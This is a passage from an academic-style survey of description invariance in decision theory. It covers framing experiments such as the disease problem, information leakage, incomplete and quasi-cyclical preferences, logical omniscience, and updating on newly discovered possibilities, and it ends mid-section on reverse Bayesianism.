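In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) rank the principles behind expected utility theory by how compelling they are. The sure-thing principle comes last because many theorists reject it, and transitivity is also open to question. Dominance and invariance seem essential, and invariance is so basic that theorists usually build it into their models without stating it as an axiom. In Savage's theory, an act has only one place in the preference ranking, however it is described.

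The simplest argument for the principle is that new wording changes nothing the agent cares about. The same things will happen in the same states with the same probabilities. (If the agent does care about the wording, like the coffee customer who resents a penalty, the list of outcomes is incomplete.)

Another argument is that an agent who violates the principle gives some control over her choices to whoever words the question, and may end up with less than she could have had. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 150 people to make two choices at once:

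- a sure gain of $240 (84% chose this), or a 25% chance to gain $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance to lose $1,000 (87% chose this)

The most common pair, chosen by 73%, was the sure gain and the risky loss. Together they amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The other two options, which only 3% chose together, amount to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether one wins or loses. When the experimenters showed another 86 people the two pairs with the sums already added up, all of them chose the better one. A smaller version with real money produced a similar pattern.

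Tversky and Kahneman also proposed a test for when two descriptions count as equivalent. If a person would decide, on reflection, that the two descriptions present the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even if she never reflects. This *reflection test* makes equivalence depend on people's own judgment after thinking it over, so experimenters can ask them instead of deciding it themselves.

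### The disease problem

In the best-known framing experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that is expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes, assuming that scientists' estimates of the consequences were exact. One group read the consequences described as lives saved, and another read them described as lives lost.

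| Wording | Certain programme | Gamble | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved, 2/3 chance that no one will be (28%) | 152 |
| Lives lost | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that 600 people will die (78%) | 155 |

If 200 of the 600 people are saved, 400 die, so the certain programme is the same in both rows. The gamble is also the same in both. Each programme saves 200 people on average, and someone may reasonably prefer either, but the share choosing the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed.

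Tversky and Kahneman explained the shift with *prospect theory*, their account of how people actually choose. According to the theory, people value results as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point. Describing the results as lives saved sets the reference point at 600 deaths. Saving 200 people then feels more than a third as good as saving 600, which favours the certain programme. Describing them as deaths sets the reference point at no deaths, and 400 deaths then feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favours the gamble.

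Expertise does not seem to protect people from framing effects. In a study of lung cancer treatments, 18% of participants favoured radiation over surgery when they read survival rates, and 44% did when they read the same outcomes as death rates. The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians than among patients. Surgery carried a 10% risk of death during or soon after the operation, while radiation carried no immediate risk. Reducing the risk of death from 10% to 0% apparently impressed people more than raising survival from 90% to 100%.

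The disease problem has replicated well, though usually with a smaller effect. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), from the Many Labs project, reports tests of 13 psychological effects on 36 samples, with 6,344 participants in all. The disease problem replicated, with an effect between 53% and 67% of the original size.

In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, the political scientist Gaines (2025) reports a failure to find a clear framing effect. In autumn 2020 he asked 1,000 Americans to imagine running their own state's pandemic policy, with 600 deaths a week at stake. Responses to the two wordings differed by only about 5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The gap was about 20 points among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, which suggests that wording can still matter when the problem feels real, although that group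 was too small for a firm conclusion. Gaines also compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. So the effect is real, and the disagreement is mainly about whether the people who show it have made a mistake.

### What a speaker's wording reveals

One defence is that the two descriptions may not give the listener the same information. In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (2006), Sher and McKenzie distinguish two kinds of equivalence. Two statements are *logically equivalent* if each must be true whenever the other is. They are *information equivalent* if, in addition, a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "He made 40% of his shots" and "he missed 60% of his shots" are logically equivalent, but a listener who hears one of them also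 knows that the speaker chose to put it that way.

Suppose a basketball recruiter does not know whether making 40% of shots is good or poor in a certain league, and thinks the two equally likely. Her colleague, who does know, says "made 40%" four times out of five if 40% is good and two times out of five if it is poor. Otherwise he says "missed 60%". By Bayes' rule, hearing "made" raises the probability that the player is good to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 2/3, and hearing "missed" lowers it to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 1/4, so she should value the player more if she hears "made". Sen's guest reasoned similarly when she declined tea from a host who had also offered cocaine.

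Speakers tend to mention whatever is more common than they expected. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie 2008) describes an experiment in which people rolled a die with black and white sides six times and reported the result. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% reported the number of black results if the die had one black side, but only 36% did if it had five.

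Listeners pick this up. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one, and poured water from one to the other. Those who were then asked for "a half-empty cup" were more likely than those asked for "a half-full cup" to hand over the one that had started full. Questionnaires showed that the participants did not know what the experiment was about.

In 2017, Leong and colleagues tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Leong (2020) includes the work in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture*. It used three groups:

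1. One group read that a player had "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots and rated his value to a team. The "made" version produced higher ratings.
2. A second group read one version or the other and estimated how a typical player performs. Those who read "made" tended to give lower estimates, so the player looked better by comparison.
3. Each member of a third group read both figures, along with the estimate of one person from the second group. They rated the player more highly if that person had read "made", although they had seen no one-sided description themselves.

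In a second experiment, the effect was much smaller for people who knew a lot about basketball and so had less need to guess what was normal. But the wording of a medical treatment's results affected them as much as it did everyone else.

If this were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear once people know that the wording carries no information. Leong told some of 439 students that a computer had picked "made" or "missed" at random, and told the others that a fellow recruiter had chosen the word. The framing effect was about the same in both groups. It did disappear in a repeated game where the speaker gained by misleading the listener. Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, similarly found in six experiments with 1,211 people that competition between speaker and listener consistently reduced the effect, while limiting the speaker's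 freedom to choose the wording reduced it only sometimes.

These results suggest that listeners draw the inference out of habit. Sher and McKenzie had anticipated this, and compared it to seeing a woman whose mouth curls slightly upwards because of a nerve disorder. Someone who knows about the disorder may still get the impression that she is happy. The habit is useful in ordinary conversation, where speakers choose their words for a reason. But a recruiter who knows that a computer tossed a coin to choose the wording, and still prefers the player who "made 40%", makes an error even by Sher and McKenzie's standard.

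Leakage also explains less about the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people complete descriptions of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So the wording of the certain programme can reveal which programme the speaker favours. But both groups tended to describe the gamble in mixed terms, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. In the original problem, both programmes have the same kind of wording, and nobody has shown that this signals a preference for either.

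### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel suggested in 2014 that people read the numbers in the disease problem as minimums, just as someone who asks to borrow £10 would usually accept £11. "200 people will be saved" would then mean that at least 200 will be saved and at most 400 will die, while "400 people will die" would mean that at least 400 will die and at most 200 will be saved. On this reading, the certain programme is better when it is described in terms of lives saved, and it is sensible to choose it only under that description.

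Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose the certain programme when told it would save 200 people and 26% when told 400 would die, a gap of 32 points. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, a gap of 16 points. In another experiment, he asked people how they had understood the numbers and found the usual effect among those who had read them as minimums, but not among those who had read them as exact.

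Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the first of these tests with about 98 people per version, where Mandel had about 38, and found a strong framing effect even with the word "exactly". They also point out that the reduction in the effect in Mandel's own data was small enough to be due to chance. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In two years of classes, with 250 students in all, 63% chose the certain programme when it was described as saving 200 people, but only 25% chose it when it was described as 400 deaths.

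Some people may well read the numbers as minimums, but this cannot be the main explanation. It also doesn't fit gambles for money well, since hardly anyone would take "a sure gain of $240" to mean $240 or more. Another experimenter, Anton Kühberger, eliminated the effect by stating that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not. This fuller description rules out the minimum reading, which might support Mandel, but it also shows everyone both the gains and the losses, so it removes the difference in framing along with the ambiguity.

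The idea does raise a problem for the reflection test. In *Description invariance*, Fisher (2023) argues that people may read a number as a minimum when they see one version alone, and as exact when they see both and have to compare them. If so, what a person says on reflection does not establish what she was choosing between before, and her earlier choices may have been reasonable. Fisher presents this as a possibility that needs testing. The results with "exactly" suggest that it would justify the choices of only some of the people who show the effect.

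Leakage and minimum readings both imply that the agent had different information under each description, or understood the options differently. Description invariance does not apply in such cases, so they do not count against it.

### Having no preference

A more fundamental objection is that the principle assumes complete preferences. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) explain this in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* by comparing indifference with the lack of a preference. Let a be the programme that saves 200 people for certain, b the gamble, and a+ a version of a that saves 201.

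Someone who is indifferent between a and b must prefer a+ to b, so a single extra life is enough to decide their choice. But many people would be torn between making sure that some survive and giving everyone a chance, and one extra life would not help them decide. Such a person prefers a+ to a, but has no preference between a and b or between a+ and b.

The difference affects what we can conclude from a framing effect. If a person's preferences are complete, exact ties should be rare, so when she chooses a under one wording and b under another, one of those choices is almost always worse by her own standards. (The disease problem can be an exception. Both programmes save 200 people on average, so someone who cares only about the average is indifferent and may choose either.) If she has no preference between a and b, neither choice is worse, and she has made no mistake by choosing according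 to the wording.

McKenzie and colleagues describe two ways such gaps arise. One is that a person's values may be imprecise. Suppose someone choosing a flat scores each one for location and size, and thinks a point for location is worth somewhere between two and three points for size. A flat that scores 5 for location and 5 for size is better than one that scores 4 and 6, because the extra point for location is worth more than the extra point for size. But she cannot rank the first flat against one that scores 4 and 7.5, because the 2.5 extra points for size fall within her two-to-three-point range.

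Values may also conflict. In Sartre's example, a student must choose between leaving to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother, and has no principle for weighing one duty against the other. José Luis Bermúdez argues that looking at such a conflict through several frames is part of being rational.

It is hard to see why rationality should require anyone to have a precise price for every hat, or an exact rate for trading a sure outcome against a chance of a better one. But incomplete preferences only permit framing effects and do not explain them. If people had no preference, they might toss a coin or always take the first option on the page. In fact they lean towards certainty when they read about lives saved and towards the gamble when they read about lives lost, and a theory such as prospect theory is still needed to explain why. Incompleteness also does not remove the worry about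 control, because an official who wants the certain programme can get it by talking about lives saved, even if no one who agrees with him has made a mistake.

How far incomplete preferences excuse framing effects also depends on how large the gaps in those preferences are. If someone would choose the gamble over saving 201 people for certain under one wording but not under the other, she may just have no preference between the two options. If the wording still reversed her choice when the certain programme saved 500, the gap would have to be very wide to excuse the reversal.

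Individually harmless choices can also add up to a harmful result. Suppose a person has a+, swaps it for b after hearing about lives lost, and then swaps b for a after hearing about lives saved. She had no preference against either swap, but together they result in one more death. Like Thornley's agent, she can avoid this by refusing the second swap because she has already given up a+, which is better than a. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that people often do something similar by sticking to an arbitrary first choice when related questions come up.

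The people who chose the sure gain of $240 and the risky loss did not protect themselves in this way. McKenzie and colleagues accept that this combination was an error, because the objection to it does not depend on complete preferences. A person may be unable to rank the options within each pair and still prefer $250 to $240 and a loss of $750 to one of $760. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such carefully constructed cases have many counterparts outside the laboratory, but Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people often make simultaneous decisions separately and would reverse some of them if they combined them. Their example of choosing investments is plausible, since few savers could work out the combined odds of everything they own without a computer.

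### What people think of the principle

Tversky and Kahneman wrote that people who gave conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wished to be consistent, but they reported no figures. When the psychologist Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said they should treat the two versions alike. The rest stood by their different answers, so by the reflection test they had not violated the principle.

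McKenzie and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether explaining the case for description invariance would change people's minds about framing. In the first, a doctor could tell a patient that a treatment cures 80% of people or that 20% remain sick. Some participants read an argument that the wording should not influence the patient, some read that it should because it may reveal the doctor's opinion, some read both, and some read neither. Just over half thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the wording, and the arguments made no significant difference.

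In the second, participants rated how fatty a packet of beef was when the description was "85% lean" and when it was "15% fat". Although they saw both, 45% gave different ratings. They then judged how reasonable it was to do so, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6:

| Participants | Before the arguments | After arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Gave different ratings | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Gave the same rating | 3.3 | 4.4 |
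| Everyone | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The arguments made people slightly more tolerant of inconsistency, and only 2% went on to change their ratings of the beef.

These two experiments concern attribute framing, where speakers' wording often carries information. Someone who says that the patient should listen to how the doctor puts it may still accept the principle for cases where the wording reveals nothing. The third experiment, which used a version of the disease problem, is therefore a better test. The certain programme was chosen by 71% of participants when the question was about lives saved and 55% when it was about lives lost, and about a fifth switched programmes between the two versions. On a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable), those who had switched rated switching 1.3 on average, and the others rated it 0.1. These ratings hardly changed after participants read that only the objective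 results matter, and also that one can reasonably look at a hard problem from more than one perspective.

This is weak evidence about whether the principle is correct. People who had just given inconsistent answers may have been defending themselves, and the results for the third experiment include only the 53% of participants who passed a comprehension test on the arguments. McKenzie and colleagues add that other wordings of the arguments might have had different effects, and that another team got rather different results with a different method. But the findings undermine the claim that people who show framing effects generally wish they did not. Even those who were consistent in the disease problem did not, on average, think it unreasonable to switch.

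### Where the principle still holds

Description invariance is hard to deny for an agent that recognises that two descriptions pick out the same options, learns nothing relevant from the choice of words, and prefers one of the options to the other. If such an agent's choice changes with the wording, it must sometimes choose the option it likes less. Fisher includes the first two conditions in a longer restatement of the principle.

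An ideal agent in Savage's theory has complete preferences and ranks acts only by their outcomes in each state, so description invariance holds for it without exception. The agent can still respond to people's wording. If it hears "missed 60%" and concludes that the player is worse than average, its probabilities change, and so does the value it assigns to hiring him.

People cannot rank some options, so the principle requires less of them. They may let the wording decide between such options, but they should not let it lead them to an option they consider worse, whether in one choice or through several choices that add up to a loss. The people who gave up $10 by considering two gambles separately broke this weaker rule. The original disease experiment cannot show whether anyone broke it, because each person saw only one version and nobody asked how many more lives the certain programme would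 have had to save to change their mind.

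## Preferences that depend on how an option is understood

Someone whose choice changes with the wording may not have noticed that both wordings describe the same option. Or she may know this and still prefer the option under only one of them. Defenders of description invariance can excuse her ignorance, but they call her irrational if she knows. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks she can be rational even then.

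### When ignorance is an excuse

Fisher begins with a perfectly rational agent who knows everything. Such an agent evaluates any object (a person, thing, property or state of affairs) the same way however it is described. Fisher then adapts this principle to people, who know much less.

Cicero and Tully are two names for the same Roman orator. A history student who does not know this admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline, thinks little of Tully's legal defences, and rates Cicero the better orator. His ratings are still coherent, so the principle needs an exception for people who do not know that two descriptions refer to the same object.

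That exception is too broad. Suppose a customer tries on several dresses, the last of which is yellow and, unknown to her, made by Givenchy. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant asked about "the Givenchy one" than if he asked about "the yellow one". Like the student, she does not know that the two descriptions refer to the same thing, but she has just worn the dress, and she learns nothing more about its fit from the maker's name. Fisher calls this snobbery. Ignorance therefore excuses a person only if she believes that the descriptions might refer to different things and the differences would justify different evaluations. The student meets this condition, because two orators with different speeches could deserve different ratings.

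Fisher makes two more changes. What matters is how the person interprets the descriptions at the time, which protects anyone who reads "200 people will be saved" as a minimum. She may also have reason to think that the circumstances differ even though the object is the same, like the recruiter who infers from "made 40%" that 40% is good for that league. In full, then, a rational person evaluates an object in the same way under two descriptions unless

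- she does not know that the descriptions, as she interprets them, share an object, or does not know that the object's circumstances are the same; and
- she believes there may be a difference that would justify evaluating it differently.

The word "justify" makes this more than a rule of consistency because, like Broome's rule for distinguishing outcomes, it requires judging which differences are worth caring about. If the assistant had asked what the dress would sell for, the Givenchy label would have been a good reason to give a different answer.

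### Failing to work something out

Fisher mentions that her principle may need another exception, for people who fail to infer everything their beliefs imply. These people are harder to model than the student because they already have all the information they need.

*Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (Lipman, 1999) describes an agent who must choose between $100 and a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of √2 is 1 and contains $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, anyone who knows what a square root is could in principle deduce that the box contains $200, but hardly anyone would know it.

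Theorists usually assume that every state is logically consistent. The digit is not 1 in any consistent state, so the box yields $200 in all of them. In Savage's framework, taking the box is then the same act as accepting $200 in cash, and the agent must value the two equally. But a real person might think all ten digits equally likely. If she cares only about the average payment, she values the box at 0.9 × $200 = $180 and would rather have $190 in cash. The theory cannot represent her doubt, because there is no state in which the box is empty.

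Philosophers call an agent *logically omniscient* if she knows everything that follows from what she knows. Lipman shows that an agent who maximises expected utility over consistent states must respond identically to any two logically equivalent pieces of information. The problem comes from identifying a piece of information with the set of states in which it is true, since equivalent pieces are true in the same states, and not from averaging utilities or from Bayes' rule. Lipman quotes Savage as writing in 1967 that he suspected any attempt to remove this difficulty would lead to paradox, though he could not prove it.

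Lipman objects to solving this problem by simply adding impossible states, such as one where the digit is 1, to Savage's list. By his count, an agent who can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits would need at least 100,000 states, only one of which is really possible, and she would have to rank all the acts defined on them. This is a strange way to model someone who is bad at calculation. Some of the states would be bizarre, such as one where multiplication works as usual but 200 × 1 is not 200. Savage's axioms would also require her to have sensible preferences if she learned that envelope *a* holds $10 more than *b*, *b* holds $10 more than *c*, and *c* holds $10 more than *a*.

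Lipman instead derives the impossible states from the agent's preferences. He starts with the possible states and the ordinary acts, and considers what the agent would prefer after receiving each consistent body of information. If she responds differently to two logically equivalent bodies of information, he adds states in which one is true and the other is not. If she takes the $100, for example, her list of states must include one in which the box is empty. He proves that, under fairly weak conditions, she then maximises expected utility over the longer list.

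One of these conditions in Lipman's model requires that if someone can deduce B from A, and C from B, she can also deduce C from A. This excludes a common kind of limited reasoner. Someone who is told only A may have just enough time to deduce B, and run out before reaching C, even though she could deduce C if she were told B.

The method is also very permissive. Lipman shows that, with enough extra states on the list, it can represent a flawless logician who violates the sure-thing principle as maximising expected utility. Like the defence of the Allais choices that added disappointment to the outcomes, this invites the complaint that the theory fits almost anything. Lipman's model describes what an agent has failed to work out, but not how much she ought to have worked out. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) is a later attempt at a theory of rational choice without logical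 omniscience. It adds that assuming logical omniscience leads to contradictions when an agent's surroundings can contain descriptions of the agent.

### Two names for one person

Unlike the agent, who could work out what is in the box by reasoning, the student could not learn that Cicero is Tully by reasoning alone. In *Precis of The Objects of Credence*, Mahtani (2024) gives the similar example of Tom, who does not know that George Orwell was Eric Blair's pen name. Tom is confident that Orwell is a writer but doubts that Blair is. Mahtani concludes that claims about credence, or degree of belief, are *opaque*, meaning that their truth can depend on which name or description they use. In *The objects of credence*, she writes that people's credences are about objects "under designators", not about the objects in themselves.

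Mahtani argues that the states, outcomes and acts in a decision table are opaque too, and applies this to a simple version of the two-envelope paradox. In the usual version, a person holds one of two sealed envelopes and knows that one contains twice as much as the other. If she calls the amount she holds *x*, the other envelope seems equally likely to contain 2*x* or *x*/2. The average is 1.25*x*, so it seems she should swap, but by the same argument she should then swap back. If she instead calls the smaller amount *s*, keeping and swapping each give her an even chance of *s* or 2*s*, so she has no reason to swap. "The amount I hold" is *s* in one state and 2*s* in the other, so her original table used one label for two different sums. Mahtani argues for a general restriction on which decision tables are acceptable.

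The choice of names can also matter for policy. Economists often assume that a policy is better if it improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. Suppose a drug would give one of two patients, Ann and Bob, ten more years of life and take four years from the other. The patient with a certain gene would benefit, but nobody knows which of them has it. Ann and Bob each have an expected gain of three years. But "the patient with the gene" is certain to gain and "the patient without it" is certain to lose, so whether the drug worsens anyone's prospects depends on how one refers to the patients. Mahtani argues that the principle is incoherent as it stands.

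It is less clear what the states should be. If they are ways the world could really have been, then on a standard account there is no state in which Orwell is a writer and Blair is not, since they are the same man. Tom would then have both high and low credence in the same set of states. One response is to keep these states and reinterpret what Tom believes. Bertrand Russell, for example, treated names as abbreviated descriptions, so Tom might doubt only that a certain schoolmate called "Blair" is a writer. Another response is to allow impossible states. Mahtani finds difficulties with every version of both responses.

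A view that explains Tom may not explain the person with the box. In *Frege's Puzzle and the Objects of Credence*, Chalmers also starts from cases with two names. He counts as relevant only the possibilities that nobody could rule out by reasoning alone. These include "Orwell and Blair are different people" but not "the digit is 1". Impossible states can handle both cases, but someone then has to say which ones to include. That question led Lipman to derive them from preferences.

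### Ranking one outcome twice

Lipman set aside agents who know that two descriptions are equivalent and respond to them differently anyway. Bermúdez argues that such agents exist and can be rational. He calls an agent's preferences *quasi-cyclical* if she prefers an outcome to some alternative under one description of the outcome, prefers the alternative under another, and knows that both describe the same outcome.

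Bermúdez takes his main examples from plays. In Aeschylus's *Agamemnon*, the Greek fleet cannot sail for Troy unless its commander, Agamemnon, sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Bermúdez says that Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. Agamemnon knows that by murdering his daughter he would be following Artemis's will.

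If preferences rank only outcomes, Agamemnon's preferences form a cycle, because he prefers the sacrifice to refusing and refusing to the sacrifice. Bermúdez replies that people rank *framed outcomes*, meaning outcomes seen in a particular way. Agamemnon can then consistently prefer following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and prefer failing them to murdering his daughter.

Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational, starting from the claim that people always choose between options under some description. Different frames bring out different reasons, and someone who faces a complicated situation should look at it through more than one. If she ends up with conflicting rankings, Bermúdez thinks they "inherit the rationality of the process that generated them", provided the frames don't contradict each other or rest on false beliefs. Dohrn (2024) notes in *Can quasi-cyclical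 preferences be rational?* that Bermúdez judges beliefs by the standards of the agent's community, so Agamemnon may rely on a prophecy.

Bermúdez also thinks such preferences are useful. Someone tempted to take $10 today instead of $11 tomorrow may manage to wait if she sees the $11 as "having resisted temptation". Another of his examples involves two people in a car stuck in snow, who must each decide whether to dig. The payoffs are:

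| | Other person stays in the car | Other person digs |
|---|---|---|
| You stay in the car | 0 each | 4 for you, 1 for them |
| You dig | 1 for you, 4 for them | 2 each |

If you think only of your own payoff, you would rather stay in the car while the other person digs than have both of you dig, but this preference reverses if you think of the two of you as a team and care about fairness. Bermúdez argues that a person can reason her way from the individual frame to the team frame, and that this helps explain why people often cooperate in such games.

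### Are they really preferences?

In *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational framing effects, and the extensionality principle*, Lau proposes a simpler reading, that Agamemnon's preferences hold only "other things being equal". Someone who prefers coffee to tea can choose tea over an overpriced, watery coffee without being inconsistent. Likewise, Agamemnon may generally prefer failing his people to murdering his daughter, and still prefer the sacrifice in this case, where refusing would also defy a goddess. On this reading, both of Bermúdez's statements are true, and Agamemnon ranks the actual options only once.

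Lau reads the other examples as people correcting their earlier preferences. If resisting temptation has value, that value was always part of waiting for the $11, and the person had undervalued waiting. If fairness leads the person in the car to change her ranking, she had not fully considered fairness. This reading is convincing for someone who changes her mind and keeps the new ranking, but it does not rule out someone who has considered everything and still feels pulled both ways, which is how Bermúdez sees Agamemnon.

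The philosopher Francesco Guala has a reply to that case too. As Dohrn explains, Guala accepts that reasons, emotions and desires can depend on the frame, but says that preferences are what an agent has after weighing them all. Shakespeare's Macbeth may wish to be king even if it means killing King Duncan, and also wish not to kill Duncan even if it means never being king. On Guala's view, these conflicting wishes are not yet preferences, because Macbeth has still to weigh them against each other.

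In *Frames and rationality*, Bermúdez (2022) responded to 27 commentaries on his proposal. According to Dohrn, Bermúdez agreed with Guala that reasons and desires depend on frames, but denied that an agent can always combine them into one frame-neutral ranking. Some reasons have force only within a frame and weaken when the agent steps back from it. For example, Agamemnon may feel the full horror of the sacrifice only while he thinks of it as murder.

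Dohrn replies that this does not show that preferences depend on frames. If a reason has no force outside its frame, it may play no part in a frame-neutral preference. Dohrn is also unsure whether Bermúdez means that such reasons would in fact lose their influence or that an agent would be mistaken to ignore them. Only the second claim would be an objection to weighing everything from a neutral standpoint.

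Fisher made a related objection in 2022. An agent who recognises that two frames present the same outcome must already be thinking of that outcome apart from either frame, and Fisher argued that this commits her to forming an overall preference about it. The second step is weaker than the first. Agamemnon can think in neutral terms, "Iphigenia dies and the fleet sails", without being able to rank that outcome against the alternative. His preferences would then be incomplete, which is different from having two opposite preferences.

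A preference that someone does not act on is also hard to distinguish from a mere wish. Bermúdez says Macbeth still prefers doing his duty to murdering the king, even though he kills Duncan, and cites Macbeth's remorse as evidence. Dohrn points out that Macbeth may have changed his preference after the murder, or may always have had a conflicting wish. Remorse fits all three explanations, so it supports Bermúdez's explanation only if one already accepts quasi-cyclical preferences.

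### Putting the frame into the outcome

Lau also suggests a way to accept rational framing effects without giving up description invariance. He cites research suggesting that students who think intelligence can grow are more likely to succeed. If so, a project may be worth starting only with that mindset. The student then chooses between doing the project with that mindset and doing it without, which are different options with different results.

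Some ethical theories go further and treat how an agent sees an act as part of the act. *Quasi-cyclical preferences in the ethics of Plato, Aristotle, and Kant* (2022) points out that, in these traditions, a person's preferences between outcomes can rationally depend on the principles or character traits they express. Giving money out of kindness differs from giving it to impress a guest, even if the recipient gets the same amount.

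These cases work because the person can have one option without the other. The student can start the project with or without the mindset, and the donor can give for either reason. Agamemnon cannot separate his options this way, because if he sacrifices Iphigenia, he both obeys Artemis and kills his daughter, however he thinks about it. One could still list "sacrifice seen as obedience" and "sacrifice seen as murder" as separate outcomes, perhaps because he would live with them differently, but then he does not have opposite preferences about one outcome. Unless something like Broome's rule limits which frames count as separate outcomes, anyone who shows a framing effect could defend their preferences in the same way.

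### Acting on two rankings

Even if quasi-cyclical preferences exist, an agent has to choose somehow. Dohrn's example is Jean Valjean in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, an ex-convict who lives under a false name and supports a town. He learns that another man will be punished for Valjean's old offences. He prefers to stay silent when he thinks of serving the town, but to confess when he thinks of taking responsibility for his past. He spends a night thinking about the decision in different ways, and then confesses.

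Dohrn accepts that this is a good way to deliberate, but argues that it would not be rational to end the night with both preferences. Bermúdez himself objects to cyclical preferences because, whatever the agent chooses, there is something she prefers to it. The same is true of Valjean, since whether he confesses or stays silent, he prefers the other option under one of his frames. Agamemnon's three-item ranking does not help him either, because the sacrifice is both first and last in it, so he cannot have the first item without the last.

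The agent could act on whichever frame is most prominent at the time, which is how the philosopher Richard Pettigrew interprets Bermúdez. Pettigrew thinks it is then more accurate to say that she switches from one consistent set of preferences to another. Dohrn adds that her choice would depend on accident. If she ought to use a particular frame, she can use it and does not need the other ranking.

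An agent who acts on the prominent frame is also easy to exploit. Someone could talk to Agamemnon about murder and charge him a small fee to cancel the sacrifice, then talk about Artemis and charge him another to reinstate it. Thornley's agent could refuse the second trade without acting against any preference. But if Agamemnon really has both preferences, refusing either trade would mean acting against one of them.

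Bermúdez told Dohrn that people with quasi-cyclical preferences may not be acting in a fully conscious, deliberate and voluntary way. This would explain how they can act against a preference, but it makes the action harder to call rational. Having two rankings also doesn't seem to help settle disputes, though Bermúdez hopes it will. An opponent of gun control who comes to share the other side's frame may understand that side better. But Dohrn objects that if she also takes on its preferences, she now has the disagreement within herself as well.

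### What each side has to give up

Fisher can keep description invariance for people who know that two descriptions fit the same thing, but a change in someone's answers is no longer enough to show that they violated it. An experimenter also has to find out what the person believed and how they understood the words. Bermúdez restricts the principle partly to bring the theory closer to how people behave. Fisher thinks this weakens that reason, since it is not clear how often people really violate the principle. She acknowledges that he has other reasons.

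Lau and Guala have to use "preference" to mean only the ranking an agent reaches after considering everything. Much of what people ordinarily call preferring then counts as a rule of thumb or a desire, and the theory does not explain how an agent gets from these to a ranking. If Bermúdez is right that some reasons cannot be weighed together, they may also have to give up completeness, because the agent will sometimes have no ranking to reach.

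Bermúdez has to weaken the connection between preference and choice. If a preference must guide deliberate choice, an agent cannot act on two opposite ones, and his own argument against cyclical preferences applies to her. If a preference need not guide choice, quasi-cyclical preferences are possible, but they are hard to tell apart from conflicting desires. He could call them desires and still recommend looking at a hard decision through several frames, as Valjean did before he confessed.

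## Discovering possibilities that were not in the model

Some agents fail to consider a possibility at all, unlike Agamemnon, who can describe everything at stake in the sacrifice even if he cannot settle on one way of seeing it. Columbus could allow for shipwreck, turning back and reaching India, but *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) points out that he could not have listed the discovery of a new continent. When an agent discovers such a possibility, it needs a probability for it and a utility for its consequences, but its old model contains neither.

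### Why Bayes' rule is not enough

Under Bayes' rule, an agent who learns A gives every proposition B the new probability P(B | A) = P(A and B)/P(A). The probability of each state in which A is false drops to zero, and the probabilities of the other states grow in proportion so that they add up to 1. The agent can only redistribute probability among states already in its state space.

Suppose the filmgoer gives a thriller a probability of 0.6 and a comedy 0.4, and then realises that the film could be a drama. The two old probabilities already add up to 1, leaving none for a drama. If she treats "drama" as having had probability zero all along, no evidence A can raise it, because zero divided by P(A) is still zero. If she learns that the film is a drama, updating requires dividing by zero. Karni and Vierø describe Bayesian learning as a process in which the agent's universe can only shrink.

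A refinement causes less trouble because no old possibility has to give up probability to a new one, but Bayes' rule does not determine how to divide each old possibility's probability among the finer ones that replace it.

Karni and Vierø make the distinction between refining and adding states precise by defining a state as a specification of which outcome each available act would have. With two acts and two outcomes, there are 2² = 4 states. Discovering a new outcome adds states, so a third outcome would add five, for a total of 3² = 9. Discovering a new act refines the existing states, so a third act would instead split each of the original four in two, giving 2³ = 8.

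Karni and Vierø's model also covers discoveries that leave the list of states unchanged. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the disease but did not see that the bowls could help spread it. The model represents this possibility as a state that was already on the list but had a probability of zero. Bayes' rule cannot raise that probability either.

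### Keeping the old ratios

Karni and Vierø propose that a discovery should not alter the relative probabilities of the old states. If P is the agent's probability function before the discovery and P⁺ the one after it, then for any two old states s and t that had positive probability,

P(s)/P(t) = P⁺(s)/P⁺(t).

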